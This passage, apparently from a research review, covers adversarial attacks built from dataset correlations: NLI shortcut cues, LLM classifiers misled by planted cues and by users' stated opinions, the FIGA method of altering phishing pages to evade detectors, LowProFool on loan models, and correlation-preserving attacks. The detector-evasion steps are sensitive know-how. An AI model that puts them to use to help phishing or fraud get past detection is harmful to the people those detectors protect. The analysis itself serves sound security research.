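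UNMASK removed co-occurring patterns together, so each drop is an upper bound on the effect of its own pattern. In one example, the premise describes temples in Nepal and the hypothesis denies that they can take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". A single edit removed four contradiction patterns, and the change in the prediction counted towards all four. On the toxicity data, removing interjections along with the other patterns lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 24 points, but removing them alone had no significant effect.

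The Nepal edit also has the opposite problem, because its new hypothesis still contains a negation: the temples "cannot" use the pagoda form. The edit passed because the word list contains "can't" but not "cannot". If a model has learned to associate negation in general with contradiction, edits like this will make its reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

### Patterns that single words don't reveal

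Nine of the ten patterns in the table depend on both sentences. An attacker who counts words in the hypothesis alone would find some of the words involved, but not the combinations.

If a model does well without seeing the premises, as Gururangan and colleagues' model did, the dataset contains artifacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can contain artifacts even if such a model does badly. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. If the premise had A, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. With C or E in the premise, the meanings of B, D and F rotated, so that every code word occurred equally often with every label.

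Each code word has a PMI of zero with every label. A model given only one sentence learns nothing about the label from its code word, but one given both sentences can get every answer right. An attacker who knew the scheme could replace B with F and turn an entailment into a contradiction, but ranking words individually would not reveal this change. Tramèr and colleagues' two altered pixels had the same structure.

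Feng and colleagues found a milder version in the real SNLI data. A BERT model given only the hypothesis got 70.1% of the labels right. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, equivalent to fixing 15% of the first model's errors. For example, given the premise noun "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the model correctly answered contradiction. The most similar training examples included children smiling at cameras, so "camera" was useful in combination with "crying", even though a person could infer almost nothing about the answer from it.

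The mistaken inference they warned about is still in use. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models did worse than chance when given only the hypothesis. It concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts, but this test can at most rule out cues in the hypothesis.

### Reading correlations out of the weights

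Anyone with access to a model's weights can look for the correlations directly. Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (*idSCD*, 2026) did this to find out which datasets a model had learned from. They trained text classifiers based on Pythia-14M, a very small language model, and computed each network's internal vector for thousands of keywords. The cosine between a keyword's vector and the weights for a class shows how strongly the model associates the two. The table of these cosines for all keywords and classes serves as the model's fingerprint. To test whether a model had learned from a particular dataset, they trained a reference model on that dataset alone and correlated the two models' fingerprints.

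They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a group of emotion datasets, the method reached an AUROC of 0.98 in distinguishing models trained on a given dataset from models trained without it. It had the best average of the five methods they compared, but scored slightly below the top method on a group of datasets that shared fewer keywords.

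This suggests that a dataset's correlations leave a recognizable trace in the model as a whole, but part of the match may come from vocabulary rather than the weights. Gobeajă and colleagues extracted keywords from each model's training text and set the scores of missing keywords to zero, so two fingerprints will also look alike if the training texts share keywords. They also didn't test whether inserting a strongly associated keyword changes a prediction. The method doesn't help an attacker who has only the data, and an attacker who has the weights can compute gradients instead.

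### Large language models as classifiers

Larger language models can also learn such cues from further training on a dataset that contains them. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the models graded solutions to maths problems, each followed by an opinion such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the other, they read a biography and decided whether the person was an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the cue.

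In the training data for the first task, 95% of incorrect solutions and 5% of correct ones came with the opinion that the solution was incorrect. In the training data for the second, 95% of attorneys and 5% of paralegals were men. The researchers reversed these proportions in the test data. The table shows the average AUROC over the six models. For the rows marked "averaged out", the researchers ran each model on every version of the cue and averaged its predictions.

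| | Maths grading | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Further training, misleading cue | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Further training, cue averaged out | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| No further training, misleading cue | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| No further training, cue averaged out | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The models learned to rely on the gender cue almost entirely from the training data, since the cue had little effect on models without that training. The user's stated opinion misled models with and without the training, because language models already tend to agree with users. An attacker could therefore exploit the opinion without any dataset. Counts from the training data would reveal the gender cue, but it would be useful only against models trained on that data.

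Matton and colleagues also derive how much an ideal learner would use such a cue. If the cue is independent of the rest of the text within each class, it shifts the log-odds by the log ratio of its frequencies in the two classes, as a word does in a naive Bayes spam filter. The log-odds of paralegal shift by ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94, for a man and by +2.94 for a woman. If the rest of a biography makes paralegal 90% likely, the ideal learner gives paralegal a probability of 99% for a woman and 32% for a man, so changing the name and pronouns changes the answer. Real cues usually overlap with other evidence, which is one reason a model's reliance can differ from this ideal.

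These planted cues are also far stronger than most natural ones. Their odds ratio is 361, compared with 3 to 10 for the patterns in MultiNLI. The experiment shows that language models of this size can learn a cue well enough to override the task, but it doesn't show that they would learn the weaker cues an attacker finds in an ordinary dataset.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, found a similar divide in misinformation detection. BERT and DeBERTa classifiers trained on data with planted cues lost 76% to 92% of their accuracy when those cues were reversed. Mistral and Llama 3, which hadn't trained on the cues, lost at most 11% of theirs, though they were only slightly better than chance to begin with.

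*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) offers a possible explanation for how a learned cue can override the rest of a text. The researchers used actors' names in film reviews as cues and traced the names' effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. Some of these heads pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review.

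A language model might also share some of SNLI's associations without further training on it. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), classifiers trained only on SNLI's hypotheses correctly labelled 82% to 88% of GPT-4's inference examples, compared with 64% to 72% of SNLI's own. GPT-4 evidently writes hypotheses with similar giveaway words, but it may not rely on those words when it classifies someone else's sentences. One could test this by inserting "nobody" and seeing whether its answer changes.

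## Phishing detectors attacked through feature rankings and class averages

Many classifiers work on *tabular* data, where each input is a row of different kinds of measurements. Changing the real object can alter several measurements at once, whereas inserting a word into a sentence leaves the other words unchanged. Phishing detectors, for example, use measurements such as the number of links on a page and the length of its URL to identify pages that imitate trusted sites to steal passwords or card details.

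In *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets* (2021), which was later revised substantially, Gressel, Hegde and colleagues attacked phishing detectors with directions taken from class averages. They called the attack FIGA. Their main dataset has 348,739 pages, of which 138,473 are phishing pages from PhishTank, a site where people report and verify phishing, and the rest are from popular websites. They computed 52 features for each page and trained six detectors: logistic regression, two neural networks, a decision tree, and two models that combine many trees (a random forest and XGBoost).

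### From class averages to a changed page

FIGA assumes that the attacker knows which features the detector uses and has the average of each one in both classes. Scaling sets the lowest value of each feature in the dataset to 0 and the highest to 1. The attack has four steps:

1. Rank the features by how well they separate phishing pages from legitimate ones. Gressel and colleagues tried five rankings. Two measure how cleanly a split on the feature divides the classes, and three depend on the performance or weights of a model trained on the data.
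2. Compare each feature's two class averages. If the legitimate average is higher, the feature should go up, and otherwise it should go down.
3. Move the n highest-ranked features in those directions, all by the same step.
4. Clip any value that has left the range seen in the dataset, and round features that must be whole numbers.

This method applies the correlation-sign rule from the linear theory to n features instead of all of them. It has the same weakness, since a detector can use a feature in the opposite direction to the difference between that feature's class averages.

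The attack would change some features in an unexpected direction. For example, it would increase the number of "suspicious" words such as "cardnumber" and "register", because the legitimate pages contain more of them on average. This is probably because large, popular sites have more content of every kind, as the legitimate pages also average more links, scripts, images and words. A detector that compares the number of suspicious words with the length of the page could still treat extra ones as a sign of phishing.

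The direction in which an attack changes a feature can also depend on how someone collected the data. In their introduction, Gressel and colleagues give the example of URL length, saying that legitimate URLs are longer and so FIGA would lengthen a phishing URL. Their appendix lists the opposite direction for this feature. They had followed links up to five levels into each legitimate site, which they note produced long URLs. An attacker who collected only home pages would have found shorter URLs and might have arrived at a different direction.

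### The size of the step

The step depends on the page:

step = (ε/n) · (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₂)

With ε = 0.57 and n = 7, a page whose scaled features add up to 10 gets a step of 0.57/7 × 10, or about 0.81, so each of the seven features moves by about four-fifths of its range unless clipping limits it. For a simpler page whose features add up to 3, the step is 0.24. Simple pages therefore get smaller changes, even though they may differ most from the large legitimate ones.

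Dividing by n keeps the total movement the same however many features the attacker picks. Against a linear detector, if every direction agrees with its weight, the phishing score falls by

step · (sum of the n absolute weights) = ε · (x₁ + … + x₅₂) · (average of the n absolute weights)

The average is highest when the attacker changes only the feature with the largest weight. Adding a second feature helps only once the first has reached the end of its range. Consistent with this, changing a single feature with ε = 0.083 completely defeated logistic regression on a phishing dataset from Lee and colleagues. In an earlier version of the paper, with ε fixed at 0.05 on the main task, the best n was between 7 and 12, and spreading the change over more features weakened the attack on nearly all the detectors.

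Demontis and colleagues used similar reasoning to design a more robust linear malware detector. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, changing the features by a total of 1 can lower the score by as much as 1 when a single feature has all the weight, but by only 1/d when d features share it equally. Training the detector to spread its weights evenly forces the attacker to change more features.

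A step of 0.81 is not small by the usual standards of research on adversarial perturbations. The one-step gradient attack on handwritten digits moved every pixel, but only by a quarter of its range. Scaling also obscures the practical size of a change, because the most extreme page in the dataset sets the top of each range. The earlier version gives the average changes for ε = 0.05 and n = 8, which for the same page is a thirteenth of the step above. With those settings, the attack added 451 links, 170 scripts and 383,196 words on average.

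Gressel and colleagues think that a perturbation should not be judged by its size in feature space, because a phishing victim sees only the page. A large change is acceptable if the page looks the same in a browser. This seems right for phishing, at least if no automated check rejects enormous pages. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe another alternative to distance, from Kireev and colleagues, which weights each change by its real-world cost. But if the page has to look and work the same, success in feature space is of little use to an attacker until somebody builds the page.

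### Results in feature space

Gressel and colleagues first changed only the feature values. They measured success as the share of previously caught phishing pages that the detector then missed. On the main dataset, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against logistic regression and both neural networks. It succeeded 96% to 99.5% of the time against the three tree-based models, but only at the largest values of ε they tested. They report an average success rate of 94% over five datasets, four on phishing and one of census records.

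Decision trees probably resist because they apply a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a page has more than 40 links. Adding links can affect the result only when the count crosses one of these thresholds. In a linear model, every small change lowers the score a little.

Crossing a threshold also sends the page down a different branch, where the tree may check features that the attacker hasn't changed. Having more links may make a page more likely to be classified as legitimate in one branch and as phishing in another, but the class averages give a single direction for the whole dataset. In the earlier version of the paper, the decision tree's performance fell at first as ε grew and then partly recovered, which fits this explanation.

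A random forest is even harder to fool, because the attacker has to change the predictions of a large share of its many different trees. On Lee and colleagues' dataset, the best attack on the random forest changed 32 features with ε = 3.67. Trees have no useful gradient, so ordinary gradient-based attacks don't apply to them directly, but Xiong and colleagues point out that they are still vulnerable to attacks that don't need a gradient, such as this one.

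### Results on real pages

The researchers built 10,000 altered phishing pages and ran them through the same detectors. They only added elements to a page's code, since removing any could have broken the page, and they left the URL alone. These limits excluded most of the 52 features, including several near the top of the ranking. The researchers also excluded yes-or-no features, because adding the same element twice doesn't change them, and the number of words, because changing it as much as the attack required could produce pages gigabytes in size. The eight remaining features were all counts.

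The other difficulty was *side effects*, which are unintended changes to features. Adding images to a page, for example, also adds text to its code. Gressel and colleagues therefore recomputed all the features from the finished pages before testing them. They opened 100 of the pages in a browser, and the pages loaded correctly and looked the same as the originals.

| Detector | Success in feature space | Phishing caught, original pages | Phishing caught, altered pages | Success on real pages |
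|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 87.4% | 86.2% | 1.4% |
| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 100% | 97.7% | 85.3% | 12.7% |
| Neural network (FastAI) | 100% | 94.5% | 74.6% | 21.1% |
| Decision tree | 96% to 99.5% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 24.0% |
| Random forest | 96% to 99.5% | 97.7% | 87.2% | 10.7% |
| XGBoost | 96% to 99.5% | 98.6% | 90.2% | 8.5% |

Gressel and colleagues give two average success rates for this experiment, 52% in their introduction and 13.05% in their abstract and conclusion. The six success rates in their results average about 13%, so the lower figure is the measured one. Nothing in the results corresponds to 52%, which may be left over from an earlier draft.

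The ranking of the detectors by vulnerability also changed. Logistic regression missed every page attacked in feature space but almost none of the real pages, while the decision tree went from one of the harder detectors to evade to the easiest. The feature-space results would therefore have been a poor guide for an attacker looking for a weak detector.

Logistic regression may have relied mostly on the URL, or given the eight counts weights that were small or partly cancelled out. Side effects could also have undone the intended changes. Gressel and colleagues attribute the overall loss mainly to the features they couldn't change, which is plausible. But they don't report how well the eight-feature attack worked before they built the pages, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from those features and how much from side effects.

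Even a 13% success rate lets many more phishing pages through. On average, the detectors missed 4.9% of the original pages and 17.4% of the altered ones. XGBoost, the most accurate detector, went from missing 1.4% to missing 9.8%, seven times as many. Gressel and colleagues argue that this increase would appeal to people who produce phishing pages in bulk. They also expect that changing URLs and removing elements would raise the success rate, though they didn't try either.

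Attackers who use gradients face the same gap. *Against All Odds* (2020), a paper on a malware detection competition, notes that a surrogate model's gradient gives a direction towards the benign class, but the attacker still has to turn that direction into a valid change to a file.

### Settings chosen on the target

For each detector, Gressel and colleagues tried 13,000 combinations of settings (52 values of n, 50 values of ε and five rankings) and reported the feature-space rate of the most successful one. A data-only attacker can't do this, because comparing the combinations requires running the target model on the altered pages. An attacker who can query the target could run the search, but testing even one page per combination would take 13,000 queries, far more than recent query attacks typically need.

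The 100% figures therefore show that a successful setting exists for each detector, but not that an attacker who had only the data would pick it. A fairer test would be to choose the settings on a surrogate model and then apply them once to the target.

The earlier version of the paper came closer to this, using n = 8 and ε = 0.05 for every detector. The researchers chose eight features because the top eight accounted for roughly 70% of the total importance in the ranking, which an attacker could work out from the data. All eight detectors in that version were vulnerable, but logistic regression was among the least affected. The same kind of model missed every page once the researchers could tune the settings.

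Tuning probably matters less for the real pages. Gressel and colleagues again searched for the best settings for each detector, this time using only the eight counts, but the search selected just two combinations: n = 5 with ε = 4 for both neural networks, and n = 8 with ε = 6 for the other four detectors. An attacker who chose a large step and most of the available features might have done about as well. But the search took place in feature space, before any side effects, so a search on finished pages might have found better settings.

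In the earlier version, the researchers retrained detectors on pages altered with two combinations of ε and n. The detectors then recognized those changes but did much worse against a change with ε = 0.01 and n = 4. Training on randomly chosen combinations left the same weakness. The researchers conclude that retraining is largely ineffective against FIGA, but a data-only attacker wouldn't know which combinations still worked after the retraining.

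### Earlier and later mimicry attacks

FIGA is one of the *mimicry attacks*, which make a malicious input resemble legitimate ones. The crudest version hides malicious code inside a legitimate file, as *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) describes for PDF documents. Demontis and colleagues rank the items in an Android app by the difference in their frequencies, which they consider more sophisticated than merging a malicious app with a benign one. FIGA uses much the same ranking method for features that can take values other than zero and one.

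Class averages are a rough guide to what legitimate inputs look like. If half of all legitimate pages have 10 links and half have 1,000, the average is 505, but no legitimate page has close to that many. FIGA also ignores how far apart the two class averages are, so it can push a feature far past the legitimate average to the extreme of the dataset.

An older attack deals with both problems by using individual legitimate examples. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, combined a gradient with mimicry to attack a detector of malicious PDF files. Their attacker looks for an x within the budget that minimizes

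F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/m) · Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here ĝ(x) is the malware score from the target or a surrogate. The sum runs over m legitimate examples xᵢ, where k is large when x is close to xᵢ and h sets how close x must be. The second term therefore rewards changes that bring the file near many legitimate ones, and λ sets the weight of this term. With λ = 0, the attack follows only the gradient.

Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry term because following the gradient alone can lead to a region with no training data, where the surrogate's score is unreliable. The attack can also get stuck before the score falls far enough. Mimicry makes success more likely but may require more changes.

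According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the extra mimicry term made little difference against support vector machines, another kind of classifier. Attacks on these succeeded with or without it, in as few as five changes, even when the attacker had only a surrogate model trained on a fifth as much data. Against neural networks, attacks that used only the gradient did poorly, but attackers with full knowledge of the model did very well once they added the mimicry term. So information about the data can help even an attacker who already has the gradient.

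In 2020, Lee and colleagues tested a mimicry attack on phishing detectors that copied the values of the most important features from legitimate pages. Gressel and colleagues compared FIGA with this attack using the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect detection. Lee and colleagues' attack reduced their random forest's score from 99.1 to 69.4, while FIGA reduced the score on the same dataset from 96.1 to 39.3. The starting scores differ, so the two attacks didn't face identical models. Copying real values also limits how far a feature can move. Both tests took place in feature space.

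More recent attacks also use averages or rankings but differ in what they require of the attacker. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a 2023 attack by Debicha and colleagues that compares each malicious input, rather than the malicious average, with the legitimate average. It therefore lowers a feature that is above the legitimate average, even if most malicious inputs would need it raised. MS-FIGA, a 2023 follow-up to FIGA, groups similar inputs into clusters, and its paper examines how few training examples the attacker needs. Other attacks avoid the features most correlated with the label.

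*FIMBA* (2024) applies a feature-importance attack to models that use genetic data, while trying to keep the altered inputs similar to real ones. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) ranks features with SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction. It then changes the top features in fixed steps for up to ten rounds and checks the result on the target. It is therefore a query attack, but its threat model at least matches how it uses the target.

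All of these attackers need to know or guess which features the target measures. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) reports that attackers who train a surrogate malware detector usually give it the same features as the target, and cites evidence that knowing those features is important to their success. A phishing attacker could guess many of Gressel and colleagues' features from published research, but a commercial detector might also use information that isn't on the page, such as the age of the domain.

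Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 papers containing 61 attacks on tabular models. They found that 44 of the papers considered whether the altered inputs were feasible, for example by keeping values in range or leaving fixed features alone. Satisfying such rules is weaker evidence of feasibility than producing a finished page, because a row of features can obey all of them and still match no page anyone could build. Only 15 papers tested whether changes made for one model also worked on another, which an attacker with only data would most need to know.

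## Perturbations that preserve correlations between features

An attacker with the model's gradient knows which way to move each feature, but following the gradient can produce a record that looks wrong, such as a loan applicant whose income has doubled while everything that usually goes with income has stayed the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that experts and automated checks often catch records that break such dependencies. Limiting the size of the change doesn't prevent this. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025), census records altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) visibly depart from the original data. Some attacks therefore take the direction of each change from the gradient and use correlations in the dataset to keep the changes inconspicuous.

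### Changing the features an expert would ignore

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, consider a bank customer who puts false information on a loan application. A model recommends a decision, and an expert may look over the form. The expert will probably check the applicant's income but not the number of pets. The paper's attack, LowProFool, is designed to win approval by changing the details that an expert would ignore.

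For an application x and a desired label t, LowProFool looks for the change r that minimizes

g(r) = L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖

The first term is the model's loss for the label the attacker wants, so lowering it moves the application towards approval. The second term penalises the weighted change v ⊙ r, which multiplies the change to each feature by that feature's weight in the vector v, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In place of the expert's judgement, Ballet and colleagues set each weight to the absolute Pearson correlation between the feature and the label, then scaled v to length 1. The attack follows the gradient of g in small steps and clips each feature to its range in the dataset. It returns the version with the smallest weighted change among those that alter the model's decision.

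For a linear model with weights w, the perturbation that reaches the decision threshold with the smallest penalty changes each feature in proportion to wⱼ/vⱼ². If two features have the same weight but one has a tenth of the other's correlation with the label, the less correlated feature changes 100 times as much. LowProFool therefore favours suppressors. In the earlier spam example, where email length has a large weight but no correlation with the label, it would pad the email and leave the links unchanged. An average spam email would need 0.63 standard deviations of extra length to reach the threshold. This perturbation is 1.6 times as large as the smallest one that works, but its penalty is zero.

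Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool on neural networks trained on four credit datasets, using 250 records from each. They compared it with DeepFool, a gradient-based attack that repeatedly treats the model as linear and steps towards the nearest point where the decision changes. The last two columns give the average size of LowProFool's changes divided by that of DeepFool's.

| Dataset | LowProFool success | DeepFool success | Size ratio, unweighted | Size ratio, weighted |
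|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94.0% | 100% | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% | 99.6% | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% | 100% | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Lending Club Loan | 94.4% | 99.6% | 1.2 | 0.58 |

LowProFool makes larger changes than DeepFool but puts more of them into features with little correlation to the label. Its changes are smaller when weighted by that correlation, but this result is nearly guaranteed because LowProFool minimizes the weighted size and DeepFool ignores it. The averages also exclude failed attacks, which were more common with LowProFool and probably involved the records that needed the largest changes. No loan officer reviewed the altered records, but on the Australian data LowProFool's weighted changes were conspicuous, at almost four times the weighted distance between a record and its nearest neighbour.

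In the same test, FGSM succeeded 0% of the time on two datasets and at most 59% on the others. This may reflect the settings more than the method, since He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) found in *TabAttackBench* that FGSM beat DeepFool on census and criminal-justice records. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) agrees with Ballet and colleagues on the size of the changes, reporting smaller L2 distances for LowProFool and DeepFool than for FGSM and projected gradient descent.

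### Weakly and strongly predictive features

FIGA, the attack on phishing detectors, makes the opposite choice and changes the most predictive features. This makes sense when nobody inspects the feature values, or when changing each extra feature takes a lot of effort. LowProFool's choice suits an attacker who expects a reviewer to check a few key fields and who can compute the model's gradient. The attacker needs the gradient because they can't tell from a feature's weak correlation with the label whether the model uses that feature, or in which direction. Ballet and colleagues suggest that a surrogate model could supply the gradient, but they didn't try it.

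Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, compared attacks that change influential features with attacks that change random ones. They trained neural networks as surrogates and sent the altered records to models built from decision trees. On records of intensive-care patients, changing influential features fooled these models 16% to 49% of the time, compared with 8% to 21% for random features. On data about hateful Twitter users, the rates were 20% to 86% for influential features and 3% to 14% for random ones.

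Attacks on influential features were also harder for automated detectors to catch. On the intensive-care data, an isolation forest flagged 50% to 65% of the successful attacks on random features and fewer than 30% of those on influential ones. An isolation forest looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest, using the whole record and giving no extra weight to the fields that matter to an expert. Random features aren't the same as LowProFool's weakly correlated ones, but the result suggests that avoiding important features can be a poor strategy when a program checks the records.

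### What breaks when features change independently

A perturbation that changes a patient's weight but not their body mass index fails the same kind of check as the debt totals in the earlier lending example. Itzhakev and colleagues point out that many dependencies have no known formula. In the intensive-care data, for example, parts of a clinical severity score depend on measurements missing from the dataset.

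Their solution is to train a regression model on unaltered records to predict each dependent feature from the others. Whenever the attack changes a record, the model's predictions replace the values of the dependent features. The attacker has to know which features are dependent, and the method can't handle circular dependencies. The correction may also leave a detectable trace, because real values scatter around a regression's predictions, so a large set of corrected records would show stronger correlations than real data. Itzhakev and colleagues made the correction part of their attack procedure for the intensive-care data, so their comparison of attacks doesn't isolate how much it helped.

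They judged coherence with separate anomaly detectors for each class. For example, if a model wrongly predicts that a patient will survive, the detector compares the altered record with those of real survivors. The *boundary attack*, a query attack, did badly on this test. It starts from random values that the model misclassifies and moves them back towards the original record. It fooled the intensive-care models at least 98.6% of the time, but an isolation forest detector flagged 95% to 97% of its successes, with a false alarm rate below 5%. On the Twitter data, query attacks changed about 103 of the 115 features, compared with about 7 for the surrogate attacks, and the isolation forest flagged all of the boundary attack's successes. The surrogate attacks also changed a correlated feature along with each pair they selected. Because the attacks differ in many ways, these results can't show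 how much of the detection came from broken correlations alone.

*Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that picks features at random and replaces each value with one drawn from that feature's own distribution. It tries up to 100 times, querying the model after each attempt. Each feature keeps nearly the same distribution across the dataset, but shuffling all the features removes the correlations between them. The attack would therefore be hard to detect by checking one feature at a time, but obvious from the correlation matrix. At similar success rates, the LowProFool attack typically disturbed the individual distributions two to ten times as much. However, a record with enough shuffled values may no longer belong to its original class, so some of the model's changed predictions may be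 correct.

### Keeping the distributions and the correlations

*Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) presents CONSERVAttack, which preserves both the distribution of each feature and the correlations between pairs of features. The attack was designed for particle physics rather than security. Particle physicists train classifiers on simulated collisions and apply them to real ones. They check a simulation by comparing its feature distributions and correlations with those of real data. Bechtle and colleagues wanted to know how badly a classifier could fail because of simulation errors that these checks would miss.

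The attack measures the change in a feature's distribution with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

D_JS = √[ (D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)) / 2 ]

Here p and q are the feature's histograms before and after the attack, m is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For correlations, the attack compares the full matrices of Pearson correlations, C:

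Δ_F = ‖C_adv − C_clean‖_F / ‖C_clean‖_F

The norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each of the ten rounds then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss for each collision, and keep only its signs.
2. For each feature, list candidate values of various sizes in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Calculate how each candidate would affect D_JS and Δ_F for the whole dataset.
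4. Choose the candidate with the lowest α·D_JS + β·Δ_F, where α and β set the importance of the two measures. Leave the feature alone if every candidate exceeds a fixed limit.
5. Stop changing a collision once the model misclassifies it.

These limits apply to the dataset as a whole, so they allow large changes to individual collisions as long as the changes offset each other. If the attack raises a particle's momentum from 40 to 60 in one collision and lowers it from 60 to 40 in another, the histogram stays the same.

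Bechtle and colleagues ran the attack on ten networks for each of two tasks. The first task was to separate Higgs boson events from background using 30 features. The attack changed the predicted class of 89% of collisions on average. D_JS stayed below 0.02 in all but one run, and Δ_F stayed below 0.2. The second task was to distinguish two kinds of particle jet using 87 features. The attack changed the predicted class of 67.5% of jets, with an average D_JS of 0.045 and an average Δ_F of 0.182.

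It is hard to say whether a Δ_F near 0.2 would pass a real check, because Bechtle and colleagues had no fixed threshold and judged the match partly by eye. Δ_F also understates the proportional change in the correlations between different features, because the matrix includes each feature's correlation with itself. Those entries are always 1, so they enlarge the denominator but add nothing to the measured change.

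They also built an example with two features to show that linear correlations can miss how features depend on each other. One class forms a round cluster in the middle, and the other forms a ring around it. The two features have no linear correlation in either class, so the attack can move points from the ring into the middle without creating one. Still, the attack changed only 35% of predictions, and each feature's distribution shifted noticeably. With only two features, each has to change a lot, whereas a larger set of 30 allows the change to be spread out.

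### A detector trained on the altered events

Another neural network could recognize the altered collisions quite easily. Bechtle and colleagues trained a detector on a mixture of original and altered collisions, then tested it on perturbations made for other copies of the classifier with the same design and training data. On the Higgs task, these perturbations fooled an undefended classifier about 70% of the time. Retraining the classifier on altered collisions reduced this to between 15% and 20%. Removing everything the detector flagged left a fooling rate of 5% to 8%.

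The attack barely changed the single-feature distributions and linear correlations, so the detector must have learned patterns beyond these. But at strict settings on the jet task, it also rejected about 20% of unaltered collisions, whether simulated or real. It was trained and tested on examples from the same attack, so the results don't show how it would handle an attack designed to evade it.

### The cost in strength

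Using correlation information makes a gradient-based attack less noticeable but usually weaker for the same budget, by an amount that the linear theory gives. He and colleagues measure how unusual a change r is with the *Mahalanobis distance*, √(rᵀΣ⁻¹r), where Σ is the data's covariance matrix. This distance gives more weight to changes in directions where the data vary little. If g is the gradient of the score, the most effective step for a given Mahalanobis distance is along −Σg, whereas under an L2 budget it is along −g.

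When two Gaussian classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, the gradient g of the best classifier is Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means. The step that disturbs the correlations least is therefore along δ, which an attacker can compute without the gradient.

In the earlier spam filter example, δ = (1, 0.5) and the correlation between links and length is 0.8. The step along the gradient that brings an average spam email to the threshold has an L2 length of 0.34 and a Mahalanobis distance of 0.72. The step along δ that reaches the threshold is 0.56 by both measures. The attacker has to move the email about 1.7 times as far in L2 length to make the change 22% less unusual in Mahalanobis distance.

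The constraints also make attacks less effective in non-linear models, where the attacker still needs the gradient. Bechtle and colleagues tried a version of CONSERVAttack that preserved distributions and correlations only in a part of the Higgs data that physicists might use for checks. The fooling rate was close to 100% in the unconstrained part and noticeably lower in the constrained part. The two parts contain different kinds of collision, which may account for some of the gap.

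Another version of the attack replaced Pearson correlation with *distance correlation*, which is zero only when two features are independent and so also captures non-linear relationships. Distance correlation takes much longer to compute, so this version used only 2,500 altered collisions for training and 1,000 for testing. The smaller sample itself weakened the attack, because each change then has more effect on the dataset's statistics. But the distance-correlation version also had a substantially lower fooling rate than a Pearson version with equally few collisions. Detectors trained on the two versions performed about equally well, so preserving the non-linear relationships weakened the attack without making it harder to detect.

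## Image classifiers and predictive patterns people do not notice

Each feature in a loan application means the same thing in every record, whereas the same pixel may show an eye in one photograph of a dog and grass in the next. A pixel's brightness is therefore a poor guide to whether a photograph shows a dog.

Suppose one class of images has vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, and another has horizontal stripes. In both classes, half of the images start with a black stripe and half with a white one. As with the two altered pixels in the 3s and 7s, no single pixel is correlated with the label, but comparing two side-by-side pixels reveals the label. Most of the useful correlations in photographs are also in patterns such as edges and textures, which a model has to compute from many pixels.

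Class averages are more useful when the objects line up. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, which helps explain why moving 3s and 7s along the class-mean difference worked. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked classifiers for all ten digits in this way. To make a digit of class i look like class j, they moved every pixel by ε = 0.3, using only the signs of the differences between the two average images:

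r = −ε · sign(mean of class i − mean of class j)

An attack on images that used only data reduced accuracy to 2% for a linear model but only to 66% for a convolutional network. It was not tested on photographs, where objects appear in different places and averaging thousands of images would leave mostly a blur.

### Useful features that small changes can reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, gives a definition of "feature" that covers such patterns. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. It could be the brightness of one pixel or a measure of how furry an animal looks. With labels y = ±1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

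E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robustly useful* if it still does so after an attacker makes the worst permitted change r to every image:

E[min over r of y · f(x + r)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *non-robust feature* here is useful for predicting the label, but a small perturbation can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label. For instance, the average of the 900 weak features in the earlier Gaussian model has a correlation of 0.95 with the label, and shifting each feature by 0.2 changes the correlation to −0.95.

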